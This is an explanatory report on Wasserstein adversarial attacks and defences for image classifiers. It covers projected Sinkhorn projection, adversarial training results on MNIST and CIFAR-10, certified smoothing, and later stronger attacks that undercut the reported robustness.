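# Adversarial training against Wasserstein perturbations, compared with certified and smoothing-based defences

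## What is a Wasserstein perturbation, and what does it mean to defend against one?

A Wasserstein perturbation changes an image by moving pixel intensity from one place to another. Its size is the amount of intensity moved multiplied by the distance it travels. Such a change can make an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "dog" or "7", mislabel a picture that a person would still read correctly. Inputs altered on purpose to have this effect are called adversarial examples. Most research on them concerns neural networks, which often mislabel adversarial examples even when they are very accurate on ordinary pictures.

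Any claim that a classifier is robust needs a limit on what the attacker may change, called the threat model, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one. The usual threat model limits changes pixel by pixel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, trace it to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which capped the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, meaning the largest change to any single pixel. Other ℓp norms combine the pixel changes differently. The ℓ1 norm adds up their absolute sizes, and the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

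### Why per-pixel limits misjudge a shift

None of these ℓp norms depends on where in the image the changes fall, so shuffling a perturbation's pixels at random leaves its size the same. Wong and colleagues give the example of a six-pixel image. Sliding the picture one pixel to the right hardly alters what it shows, but it changes each pixel by the maximum amount, so the perturbation is very large in ℓ∞. Turning every pixel a little greyer is a small change in ℓ∞ but a large one when measured by the movement of intensity, because the intensity on the left has to travel halfway across the image.

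Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, shifted test images from MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image width. The average ℓ2 change was 5.2, 8.1 and 10.3, and the average Wasserstein distance was 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2. The two measures have different units, so only their growth can be compared. Making the shift four times as long roughly quadrupled the Wasserstein distance but only doubled the ℓ2 change. The ℓ2 change probably grows more slowly because once a pen stroke has left its old position entirely, moving it further changes no additional pixels. An ℓ2 limit loose enough to allow a visible shift also allows a good deal of noise unrelated to shifts. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, argue more generally that ℓp distance is a poor measure of how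 similar two images look to people.

### The distance and the ball

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats an image as a heap of material spread over the pixel grid. Take two images x and y with n pixels each and no negative values, and scale each so that its pixels sum to 1. The scaled intensity is the image's mass. Two tables then define the distance. The cost matrix C holds the price Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. The transport plan Π holds the amount Πᵢⱼ that actually makes that journey. Mass that stays where it is counts as a journey from a pixel to itself, at no cost. The distance is the price of the cheapest plan that turns x into y:

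W(x, y) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = yⱼ for every j.

The first constraint ensures that all the mass of each original pixel is assigned to pixels in the new image, and the second ensures that each pixel in the new image receives exactly the mass it should hold. Since the objective and the constraints are linear in Π, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The program is large because the plan has n² entries, which means 614,656 unknowns for a single MNIST digit of 784 pixels.

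The distance depends on C. In their main experiments, Wong and colleagues use the straight-line distance between pixel positions, so a step to the next pixel has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. This choice gives the 1-Wasserstein distance. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, measure distance along rows and columns instead, so a diagonal step has length 2. The two versions never differ by more than a factor of √2, and Levine and Feizi divide their radii by √2 to match the straight-line version.

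The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images within Wasserstein distance ε of x. It surrounds a single image, whereas the ball in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) surrounds the whole data distribution. A radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, or any mixture with the same total. Sliding a whole digit one pixel across a black background moves all of its mass by one pixel, which is a distance of 1.0, ten times that radius. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore excludes the whole-image shift that motivates the distance, but allows small parts of the picture to move.

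### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels with values (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If the attacker moves 0.1 of mass from the second pixel to the third, the result is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), and its Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the attacker instead moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the last, the result is (0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.1), and the distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

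| New image | ℓ1 change | ℓ∞ change | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In both cases one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1, so the two changes are the same size under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But the first image lies on the edge of the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, while the second lies well outside it.

An attacker could also reach the first image by sending 0.1 from the first pixel to the third and refilling the first pixel with 0.1 from the second. That plan has a transport cost of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, but the distance is still 0.1 because the definition uses the plan with the lowest cost.

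For pixels in a single row, the distance can be computed without searching over plans, and Levine and Feizi use this shortcut to explain their method. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, at every position, between the two images' running totals of pixel values from the left. Each difference is the mass that has to cross the boundary between two neighbouring pixels. The running totals are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 for the original, 0.5, 0.9, 1, 1 for the first new image, and 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 1 for the second. The first new image differs from the original by 0.1 at one position, and the second differs by 0.1 at three positions, so the distances are 0.1 and 0.3, as before. Two-dimensional images have no such shortcut, since mass can take many routes between the same two points.

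Levine and Feizi also prove that the ℓ1 change is never more than twice the Wasserstein distance, because every unit of mass that moves lowers one pixel, raises another, and travels at least one pixel. The ℓ1 change equals this bound for the first image in the table (0.2 against 2 × 0.1) and is well below it for the second (0.2 against 0.6).

### Radii on different scales

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing how the images were normalised, and papers on this subject normalise differently. The difference is greatest for colour images, which have separate red, green and blue channels. The attacks in this literature move mass only within a channel. Levine and Feizi scale the three channels together to a total mass of 1, which matches Wong and colleagues' description of a radius of 0.1 as moving 10% of the image's mass by one pixel. Hu and colleagues scale each channel separately to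 a mass of 1 and add the three distances.

Suppose an attacker moves a tenth of the mass in every channel by one pixel. The distance is 0.1 under the first convention and 0.3 under the second. If the attacker moves a tenth of the mass in only the blue channel, and that channel holds a fifth of the image's total mass, the distances are 0.02 and 0.1. The ratio between the distances changes from three to five, so no single factor converts one scale into the other. Hu and colleagues also multiply their reported radii by the number of pixels. MNIST has only one channel, so their radius of 100 can be converted by dividing by 784, which gives about 0.13. Wu and colleagues set the budget as a share of the image's total mass, which is close to the original convention, though they mention a slight difference in normalisation.

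From here on, this report uses Wong and colleagues' scale, in which the total mass is 1 and distances are measured in pixels. The scale has a weakness, because Hu and colleagues found flaws in the first definition of the Wasserstein ball.

### Searching for the worst image, and training on it

With a ball in hand, an attack becomes an optimisation problem. A network's loss is a number that is high when the network gives little weight to the correct label. The attacker looks for the image in the ball with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built attack and defence into one formula on this basis. Write θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and B(x, ε) for the ball around x. The defender wants

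min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's.

The standard method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel grew brighter. Despite the word "descent" in the name, the attacker then takes a step in a direction that raises the loss. If the step leads outside the ball, the attacker replaces the image with the nearest one inside, measured by ℓ2 distance. A simpler attack takes only one step.

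After every step, the attacker must project the image back to the nearest permitted one. For an ℓ∞ ball, this only requires limiting each pixel change to at most ε. For a Wasserstein ball, the projection is a separate optimization problem that involves searching over transport plans. Wong and colleagues made the attack practical by approximating this projection.

In adversarial training, the defender runs PGD on each training image for a fixed number of steps against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. The network therefore trains on the worst case PGD finds in those steps, rather than the true worst case.

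How much this matters depends on the attack. The loss surface has many local maxima, and an attack that climbs from one starting point may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this for ℓ∞ balls by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. Projecting a point back onto an ℓ∞ ball is easy and exact, so these results can't be assumed to hold for Wasserstein balls, where an inaccurate projection can limit the search however smooth the loss surface is.

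### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any base classifier, without searching for a worst-case image. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the base classifier label each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top label with probability at least p and every other label with probability at most q, the new classifier's label cannot change for any perturbation with ℓ2 norm below the certified radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, R is about 0.64; with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01 it is about 1.16. The guarantee holds because the distributions of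 noisy copies before and after a small shift of the image overlap heavily, which limits how much the label probabilities can change, whatever the base classifier does. In practice, p and q cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates bounds on them from samples, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the largest set of perturbations Gaussian noise can certify is an ℓ2 ball, and they suspected that other noise would suit other sets. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described the method as the state of the art for ℓ2 certification.

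### Adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy

The two defences are scored differently. Researchers want to know the true robust accuracy at radius ε, which is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label to the image and to every other image in the ball around it. Nobody knows how to compute this exactly for large neural networks, so researchers bound it from above or below.

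Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. It can overstate robustness but not understate it, because any image the attack breaks is certainly breakable, while an image that survives may have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Wu and colleagues showed how large this error can be by attacking the same ordinarily trained network in three ways. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and a Wasserstein radius of 0.005. The network's accuracy was 85.7% under the attack of Wong and colleagues at its original settings, 65.6% when that attack was tuned to approximate more accurately, and 3.4% under a new attack that uses an exact projection to bring perturbed images back within the radius.

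Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. No attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below this share, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Levine and Feizi argue for certificates on the grounds that defences without them tend to be broken by new attacks, and the repaired versions may be broken too. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses the same measure for classifiers of topological summaries of data, so the measure does not depend on smoothing or on images.

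Certificates can greatly understate robustness, though, so an image that a method fails to certify may still be safe. Getting the guarantee also lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. To certify even 12% at a radius of 3.0, they needed four times as much noise, which lowered clean accuracy to 44%.

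For any one classifier at any one radius, certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy. If the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier exceeds the adversarial accuracy of an adversarially trained one, the smoothed classifier is more robust at that radius. If the adversarially trained classifier has the higher score, we can't tell which is more robust, because adversarial accuracy may overestimate robustness and certified accuracy may underestimate it. Running the same attack on both classifiers allows a direct comparison, but only for that attack, and a stronger one can reverse the order.

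## How did Wong, Schmidt and Kolter train against Wasserstein perturbations, and what did they find?

Wong and colleagues used the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues but replaced the ℓ∞ ball with a Wasserstein ball. This makes the projection step in PGD much harder, because the attacker has to optimize over transport plans to find the nearest image in the ball. Much of their paper is about finding that image quickly.

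### Why the projection is hard

Let x be the original image, scaled to a total mass of 1, and let w be the image after a gradient step. The projection is the image z that solves

minimise ½‖w − z‖² over z ≥ 0 and Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ ε.

Here Π1 is the row sums of the transport plan, Πᵀ1 is its column sums, and ⟨Π, C⟩ is its total cost, Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ. The constraints allow exactly the images that an attacker can make from x with a transport cost of at most ε. Minimizing the objective gives the one closest to w.

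With a squared objective and linear constraints, this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve in principle. But the solver has to search over all n² entries of the plan as well as over images. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the plan for that channel alone has more than a million entries. The attacker also has to solve a new problem after every gradient step, up to 400 times per picture in the CIFAR-10 tests, and adversarial training repeats the attack on every training image in every pass through the data. Wong and colleagues judged that exact solutions would take too much computation, so they looked for a similar problem they could solve quickly.

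### Adding entropy

They found it in earlier work on the Wasserstein distance itself. In 2013 Cuturi had shown that the distance becomes quick to approximate once the objective includes an entropy term. The computation then reduces to the Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix until they have the required sums. Wong and colleagues added the same kind of term to the projection:

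minimise ½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, with the same constraints as before.

The new sum is low when the plan spreads its mass over many journeys and high when it concentrates it on a few. A large value of the constant λ gives the sum little weight, which keeps the problem close to the exact projection.

The term Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ makes the problem easier to solve because its slope, 1 + log Πᵢⱼ, falls without limit as Πᵢⱼ approaches zero. The best plan therefore puts some mass on every route from a nonzero pixel. Since these entries are all positive, we can use calculus to derive a formula for each. In the exact problem they can be zero, and a solver must work out which of the million entries are.

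To get that formula, Wong and colleagues attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, which is a number that acts as a price for breaking it. The multiplier αᵢ goes with the requirement that row i of the plan sums to xᵢ. The multiplier βⱼ goes with the requirement that column j sums to zⱼ, and ψ ≥ 0 goes with the limit on total cost. After multiplying the objective by λ for convenience, they have

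L = (λ/2)‖w − z‖² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ + ψ(⟨Π, C⟩ − ε) + Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ βⱼ(zⱼ − Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ).

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to Πᵢⱼ and zⱼ are zero. Those two conditions give

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ) and zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ.

The whole plan can now be computed from n values of α, n values of β and a single ψ. For an MNIST digit, that means 1,569 numbers instead of 614,656. The middle factor in the plan shrinks exponentially with the distance the mass moves, at a rate set by ψ.

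Putting both formulas back into L leaves the dual problem, which is to maximise

g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖²/(2λ) − ψε + αᵀx + βᵀw − Σᵢⱼ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ).

The regularised projection is a convex problem, so the values of α, β and ψ that maximise g also give its solution.

### What each update corrects

The projected Sinkhorn iteration improves one group of multipliers at a time, because no single formula maximises g over all of them together. It holds the other groups fixed during each update and cycles until the values settle. Every αᵢ and βⱼ starts at log(1/n), and ψ starts at 1.

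**The α update.** Setting the derivative of g with respect to αᵢ to zero gives

αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ).

This step rescales row i of the plan so that the total mass assigned from pixel i, including the mass that stays there, equals the pixel's mass in the original image. A black pixel has xᵢ = 0, so its row becomes zero and no mass moves from it. Cuturi's iteration contains the same step.

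**The β update.** Write Sⱼ for Σᵢ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1). The derivative with respect to βⱼ is zero when

wⱼ − βⱼ/λ = Sⱼ exp(βⱼ).

The left side is the value of pixel j in the projected image, and the right side is the mass that the plan delivers there. This update therefore corrects any disagreement between the image and the plan. Ordinary algebra can't isolate βⱼ, because it appears both inside and outside the exponential. The Lambert W function handles equations of this kind: W(a) is the number t for which t·eᵗ = a, so W(e) = 1. With t = λwⱼ − βⱼ, the condition becomes t·eᵗ = λSⱼ exp(λwⱼ), and so

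βⱼ = λwⱼ − W(λ exp(λwⱼ) Sⱼ).

Since t also equals λzⱼ, and W of a positive number is positive, the update never produces a pixel with negative brightness.

**The ψ update.** The derivative of g with respect to ψ is ⟨Π, C⟩ − ε, the amount by which the current plan exceeds its budget. Here there is no closed formula, so Wong and colleagues take a Newton step, which divides the slope by the curvature:

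ψ ← ψ + s(⟨Π, C⟩ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ².

If the transport plan exceeds the Wasserstein limit, ψ rises, and the factor exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) reduces the longest-distance transfers most. If the plan is under the limit, ψ falls and mass can move further. The step size s starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it whenever the full step would make ψ negative.

Each update satisfies one requirement but usually disturbs the others, so the cycle has to repeat. With the small windows described below, the algorithm typically converged after 30 to 40 rounds on CIFAR-10. It then computes the projected image as zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ.

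### The updates on two pixels

In an image of two neighbouring pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4), a gradient step might produce w = (0.3, 0.7). Getting from x to w means moving 0.3 units of mass one pixel to the right. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows only a third of that movement, so the exact projection of w is (0.5, 0.5).

With λ = 1, the first α and β updates of projected Sinkhorn give a plan that sends 0.29 to the right and 0.14 to the left, for a total transport cost of 0.43. This is far over the budget of 0.1, so the Newton step raises ψ from 1 to about 1.77. After more rounds, ψ settles near 2.38, and the plan sends 0.0785 to the right and 0.0215 to the left, which uses exactly the budget. The two flows partly cancel, so the net movement is only 0.057 and the result is (0.543, 0.457). Its true Wasserstein distance from x is also 0.057, because the optimal plan between the two images moves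 mass only to the right.

The entropy term causes the return flow by favouring plans that spread their mass. With λ = 10, the return flow almost vanishes and the result comes within a thousandth of (0.5, 0.5). Real images need a much larger λ because each pixel holds far less mass. The average pixel of a normalised MNIST digit holds 1/784 of the total, about 0.0013. The multiplier βⱼ equals λ(wⱼ − zⱼ), so when the differences are about a thousandth, λ must be in the thousands to have the same effect as λ = 1 or λ = 10 on two large pixels.

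Wong and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000. Small values blurred the projected image, and the attack then needed a larger radius to fool the network. The blur was so severe that the attack failed in every case at 1 and 10, and in almost every case at 100. They also varied the exponent p in the transport cost. A higher p made the images blockier and offset the blur a little, but it also raised the radius because it increased the transport cost of moving pixel mass long distances. For the main experiments they kept the 1-Wasserstein distance, with λ = 1,000 on MNIST and 3,000 on CIFAR-10.

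They stress that any image satisfying the constraints of the regularised problem lies inside the true ball, so an adversarial example found with the approximation is still valid. The approximation may weaken the attack, however, as in the two-pixel case, where a nominal radius of 0.1 yields a change of 0.057.

### Moving mass only to nearby pixels

Even with so few multipliers, each round of updates involves the full n × n cost matrix. The original Sinkhorn iteration needs two operations of that size per round, and the projected version needs eight. Wong and colleagues therefore restricted the attacker to local transport plans, which move mass only within a k × k window centred on its original pixel. The work per round then grows with nk² instead of n². With a 5×5 window, each MNIST pixel has 25 possible destinations instead of 784, and the plan has at most 19,600 entries. Colour images get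 a window in each channel.

A local plan is still a valid transport plan, so the restriction can only make the attack weaker. Every PGD projection starts again from the original image, so the attack can't chain several short moves to carry mass more than two rows or two columns from where it began.

Wong and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack with different window sizes on two networks, one with standard training and one certified against ℓ∞ perturbations. The attack was weaker with a 3×3 window. At a radius of 1.83, the standard network kept 2.8% accuracy instead of falling to zero, and the certified network kept 41%. The other sizes they tried performed about equally well, which supports the choice of 5×5 for this attack, though a more accurate attack might still benefit from moving pixel mass farther.

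They also note that a different dual formulation would give an even faster algorithm for the 1-Wasserstein distance, but they preferred the general version because it accepts any cost matrix.

On MNIST, the Wasserstein attack's changes follow the pen strokes, while an ℓ∞ attack also alters the empty background. This is partly because the transport plans are local. A black pixel has no mass to move, and it can receive mass only if a lit pixel lies inside the window around it, so the background far from the digit can't change.

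### Training with a growing radius

Adversarial training usually fixes one radius in advance, but Wong and colleagues let it grow during the attack on each training image. On MNIST the attack starts at ε = 0.1 and multiplies the radius by 1.4 after every five PGD steps. It stops when the network mislabels the image or after 50 steps, so the radius can reach 0.1 × 1.4⁹, or about 2.1. On CIFAR-10 the radius starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.5, up to 0.38. Each PGD step moves the pixels up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the gradient, and projected Sinkhorn then returns the image to the Wasserstein ball of the current radius. The network then trains on the attack's final image.

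They grow the radius to avoid what they call a "robustness cliff", where a network trained against one radius may lose much of its robustness when the attacker's budget is only slightly larger. Growing the radius should also do less harm than training only at the largest radius, where some perturbed images may be impossible to classify correctly. On MNIST, a radius of 2 is enough to slide an entire digit by two pixels or to redraw parts of it, and some of the redrawn digits may look like other digits. With a growing radius, an image that fools the network at a radius of 0.2 never reaches a radius of 2 in that pass.

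This training differs from the min–max formula of Mądry and colleagues, which uses the highest loss inside a ball of fixed size. Wong and colleagues stop the search at the first mistake, so the network trains on images that have only just crossed into the wrong class, and each image has its own radius. They describe the training attack as a weaker version of their test attack, adopted to save computation. They give no results for a network trained at a fixed radius, so their experiments can't show whether the growing radius prevented a sudden drop in robustness, or how much of the final robustness it accounts for.

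The test attack follows the same pattern but increases the radius more slowly and runs for more steps. On MNIST, the radius starts at 0.3 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every ten steps, for up to 200 steps, to a maximum of about 2. On CIFAR-10, it starts at 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.17, for up to 400 steps, to a maximum of 0.53. If the CIFAR-10 radius also grows every ten steps, as its end point implies, the test attack takes about 300 steps to reach 0.1, compared with about 30 for the training attack.

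### Results on MNIST

The MNIST experiments compare four networks. The first had standard training. The second adds binarisation, which turns every pixel fully black or fully white before classification and is reputed to make adversarial examples on MNIST trivial to stop. The third, from earlier work on certified defences, is provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The fourth was trained on Wasserstein adversarial examples.

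The attack fooled the standard network on 50% of digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) give figures for all four networks at a radius of 1.0 in a summary published with the code for *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates*. The table below shows these alongside the CIFAR-10 results, with the clean accuracies from the paper.

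| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 4% | 94.7% | 3% |
| Binarised | 98.7% | 14% | not tested | not tested |
| ℓ∞-certified | 98.2% | 48% | 66.3% | 61% |
| Adversarially trained | 96.95% | 86% | 80.7% | 76% |

The 4% for the standard MNIST network differs slightly from the paper, where a success rate of 94% would leave 6%. The gap may arise because the radii in the test attack skip 1.0, going from 0.94 to 1.04. This difference doesn't change the comparison between networks.

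Binarisation helped only slightly. It removes small changes in brightness, but a Wasserstein attacker can concentrate mass on a few pixels at the edge of a stroke, which is probably enough to flip them from black to white. On the one digit that Wong and colleagues illustrate, a 5, the binarised network failed at a radius of 0.44, the standard network at 0.53, the certified network at 0.78 and the adversarially trained network at 0.86.

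Adversarial training gave the best result by a wide margin, but it lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. Of the four networks, only the adversarially trained one kept some accuracy under attack at every radius up to about 2. The ℓ∞-certified network came second, although it wasn't trained against Wasserstein perturbations. At a radius of 1.0, the attack failed on about half of the digits that this network had classified correctly, compared with 89% for the adversarially trained network.

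### Results on CIFAR-10

On colour pictures, the standard network, an 18-layer model called ResNet18, misclassified 25% at a radius of 0.01 and 97% at a radius of 0.1. The MNIST network needed a radius about ten times as large to do that badly.

One likely reason is that a small radius allows large changes to a picture without a black background. For example, the pixels of a uniform grey image at half brightness can be divided into dark and light squares, like a chessboard. If every dark square passes a tenth of the full brightness range to a different neighbouring light square, a tenth of the total mass moves by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Every pixel in the image changes by about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

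In the paper's main result, adversarial training raised accuracy against Wasserstein perturbations of radius 0.1 from 3% to 76%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. This 14-point drop is much larger than the one on MNIST.

The ℓ∞-certified network scored 61% under attack, which Wong and colleagues call a remarkable transfer of robustness. Its proof can't explain the score, because it covers changes of at most 2 steps out of 255 in any pixel, and the chessboard perturbation changes every pixel by more than twelve times as much. The score is low mainly because the network's clean accuracy was only 66.3%. The attack left 92% of its correct classifications unchanged, compared with 94% for the adversarially trained network.

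So at this radius, nearly all of adversarial training's 15-point lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. The two networks also differ in size, with the certified network smaller than ResNet18, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. On MNIST, training on Wasserstein perturbations gave much more protection against this attack than training on ℓ∞ perturbations. The CIFAR-10 figures at a radius of 0.1 don't show the same advantage.

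### One projection for training and testing

The results for the standard networks are the most certain. Adversarial accuracy can overstate robustness but not understate it, so the standard CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 is at most 3%.

For the adversarially trained networks, 76% and 86% are also upper limits, but these could be far above the true values. The training and test attacks use the same projection, entropy constant, 5×5 windows and sign-based gradient step, though they differ in the number of steps and in how fast the radius grows. Testing with the longer attack shows whether the network had merely learned to withstand a 50-step search, but not whether it resists images that projected Sinkhorn rarely or never produces.

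The two-pixel example suggests that those images lie near the edge of the ball. If the entropy term keeps the attack away from the edge, both training and testing take place in the interior, and a network can score 76% at a nominal radius of 0.1 while remaining weak near the boundary. Later measurements are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues found that the projection's outputs fell well short of the permitted distance, and Hu and colleagues report that the attack often used less than half of it.

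The ℓ∞-certified network is a partial control because it wasn't trained with projected Sinkhorn. Its 61% accuracy under attack can't be the result of fitting to the test attack, though it may still be high because the attack is weak. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate would have given a lower bound, but Wong and colleagues found that the certification methods they considered gave no useful bound for Wasserstein balls. They published the weights of their trained networks, so other researchers could attack the same models with a different projection and gradient step.

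## Did the result survive stronger attacks?

Most of the reported robustness did not survive stronger attacks. In 2020 two groups attacked the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained. Hu and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20% at a radius well below 0.1, where the original attack had left it at 76%. Wu and colleagues found that the MNIST network was easier to fool than one with no adversarial training. Both groups then trained new networks against their own attacks and recovered part of the lost robustness.

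### Dimming an image costs nothing

Wong and colleagues' definition of Wasserstein distance scales every image to a total mass of 1, so two images that differ only in overall brightness are at distance 0. Hu and colleagues divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30, which left each image at distance 0 from the original, and the adversarially trained network mislabelled 86% of the digits.

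At a thirtieth of its brightness, a white pixel has a value of 8.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a person would struggle to see the digit. Hu and colleagues also show a digit that the network misclassifies at a third of its brightness, though a person can still read it easily. The original PGD attack could not have produced either image, because it restored the brightness by multiplying each projected image by the original image's total mass. The accuracies that Wong and colleagues reported therefore don't depend on this flaw, but their definition allowed changes that their attack never tested.

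Hu and colleagues repaired the definition by adding two conditions to the ball:

B(x, ε) = all images x′ with W(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j.

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values, so the first new condition keeps the total mass fixed. The second keeps every pixel's value between black and white.

### Pixels brighter than white

Moving mass into a bright pixel can push its value above 1, the value for white. The original attack clipped such pixels back to 1 after each projection. Clipping removes mass, and the clipped image may be further from the original in Wasserstein distance than the projected image was. This problem doesn't arise in an ℓ∞ ball, where clipping only brings a pixel closer to its original value.

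A row of five pixels with brightness (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 1) shows how clipping can push an attack over its budget. The total brightness is 2.5. Moving 0.25 from the second pixel to the first gives (1.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 1), at a distance of 0.25/2.5 = 0.1. Clipping the first pixel to 1 reduces the total to 2.25. When both images are scaled to a mass of 1, the second pixel has lost mass and the pixels at both ends have gained it, so some mass has in effect moved three pixels to the right. The distance is now 0.178, which is 78% over a budget of 0.1.

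Images from the original attack usually stayed so far inside the Wasserstein ball that clipping rarely pushed them out. When Hu and colleagues combined the original projection with stronger gradient steps, the clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and some by more than 200%. They had to fix this before they could fairly claim to have a stronger attack.

Their fix builds the white limit into the projection. It adds the constraint zⱼ ≤ r, where r = 1/‖x‖₁ is the value of a white pixel after normalisation, and gives each pixel one more multiplier, φⱼ. The projected image and the new update are

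zⱼ = wⱼ − (βⱼ + φⱼ)/λ and φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ).

For a pixel that stays below white, φⱼ is 0 and the formula is the same as before. For a pixel that would go above white, φⱼ takes the value that makes zⱼ equal to r. The updates for α and ψ don't change.

The constraint made the attack slightly weaker. On the standard MNIST network, the average radius at which the original attack succeeded rose from 0.443 to 0.460. When Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step, the average fell to 0.135.

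### Larger steps in a better direction

The original attack used a sign-based step that changed every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range. Hu and colleagues changed the step's size and direction.

The step size is 0.06, measured in normalised mass. Before projection, a single step can therefore add 6% of the image's total mass to one pixel, whereas the average pixel of an MNIST digit holds about 0.13%. The projection then reduces the change to fit the budget.

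They stepped along the gradient itself, which is the steepest direction under the ℓ2 norm. If the gradient at three pixels is 1, 0.1 and −0.1, a sign-based step changes all three by the same amount, while a step along the gradient changes the last two by only a tenth as much as the first. The gradient step probably works better under a tight transport budget because it uses little of the budget on pixels that hardly affect the loss.

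Hu and colleagues tested the effects of larger steps and of stepping along the gradient separately on the adversarially trained networks. At a radius of 100 on their scale, the original attack left 94% accuracy on MNIST. Larger steps reduced it to 88%, and larger steps along the gradient reduced it to 39%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 82%, 55% and 20%. The change of direction accounts for most of the drop in accuracy on MNIST at this radius, and both changes matter on CIFAR-10.

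### What the radii mean

On MNIST, a value of 100 on Hu and colleagues' scale is a radius of about 0.13. The conversion for colour images is less certain, because they don't say which pixel count they multiplied the radii by.

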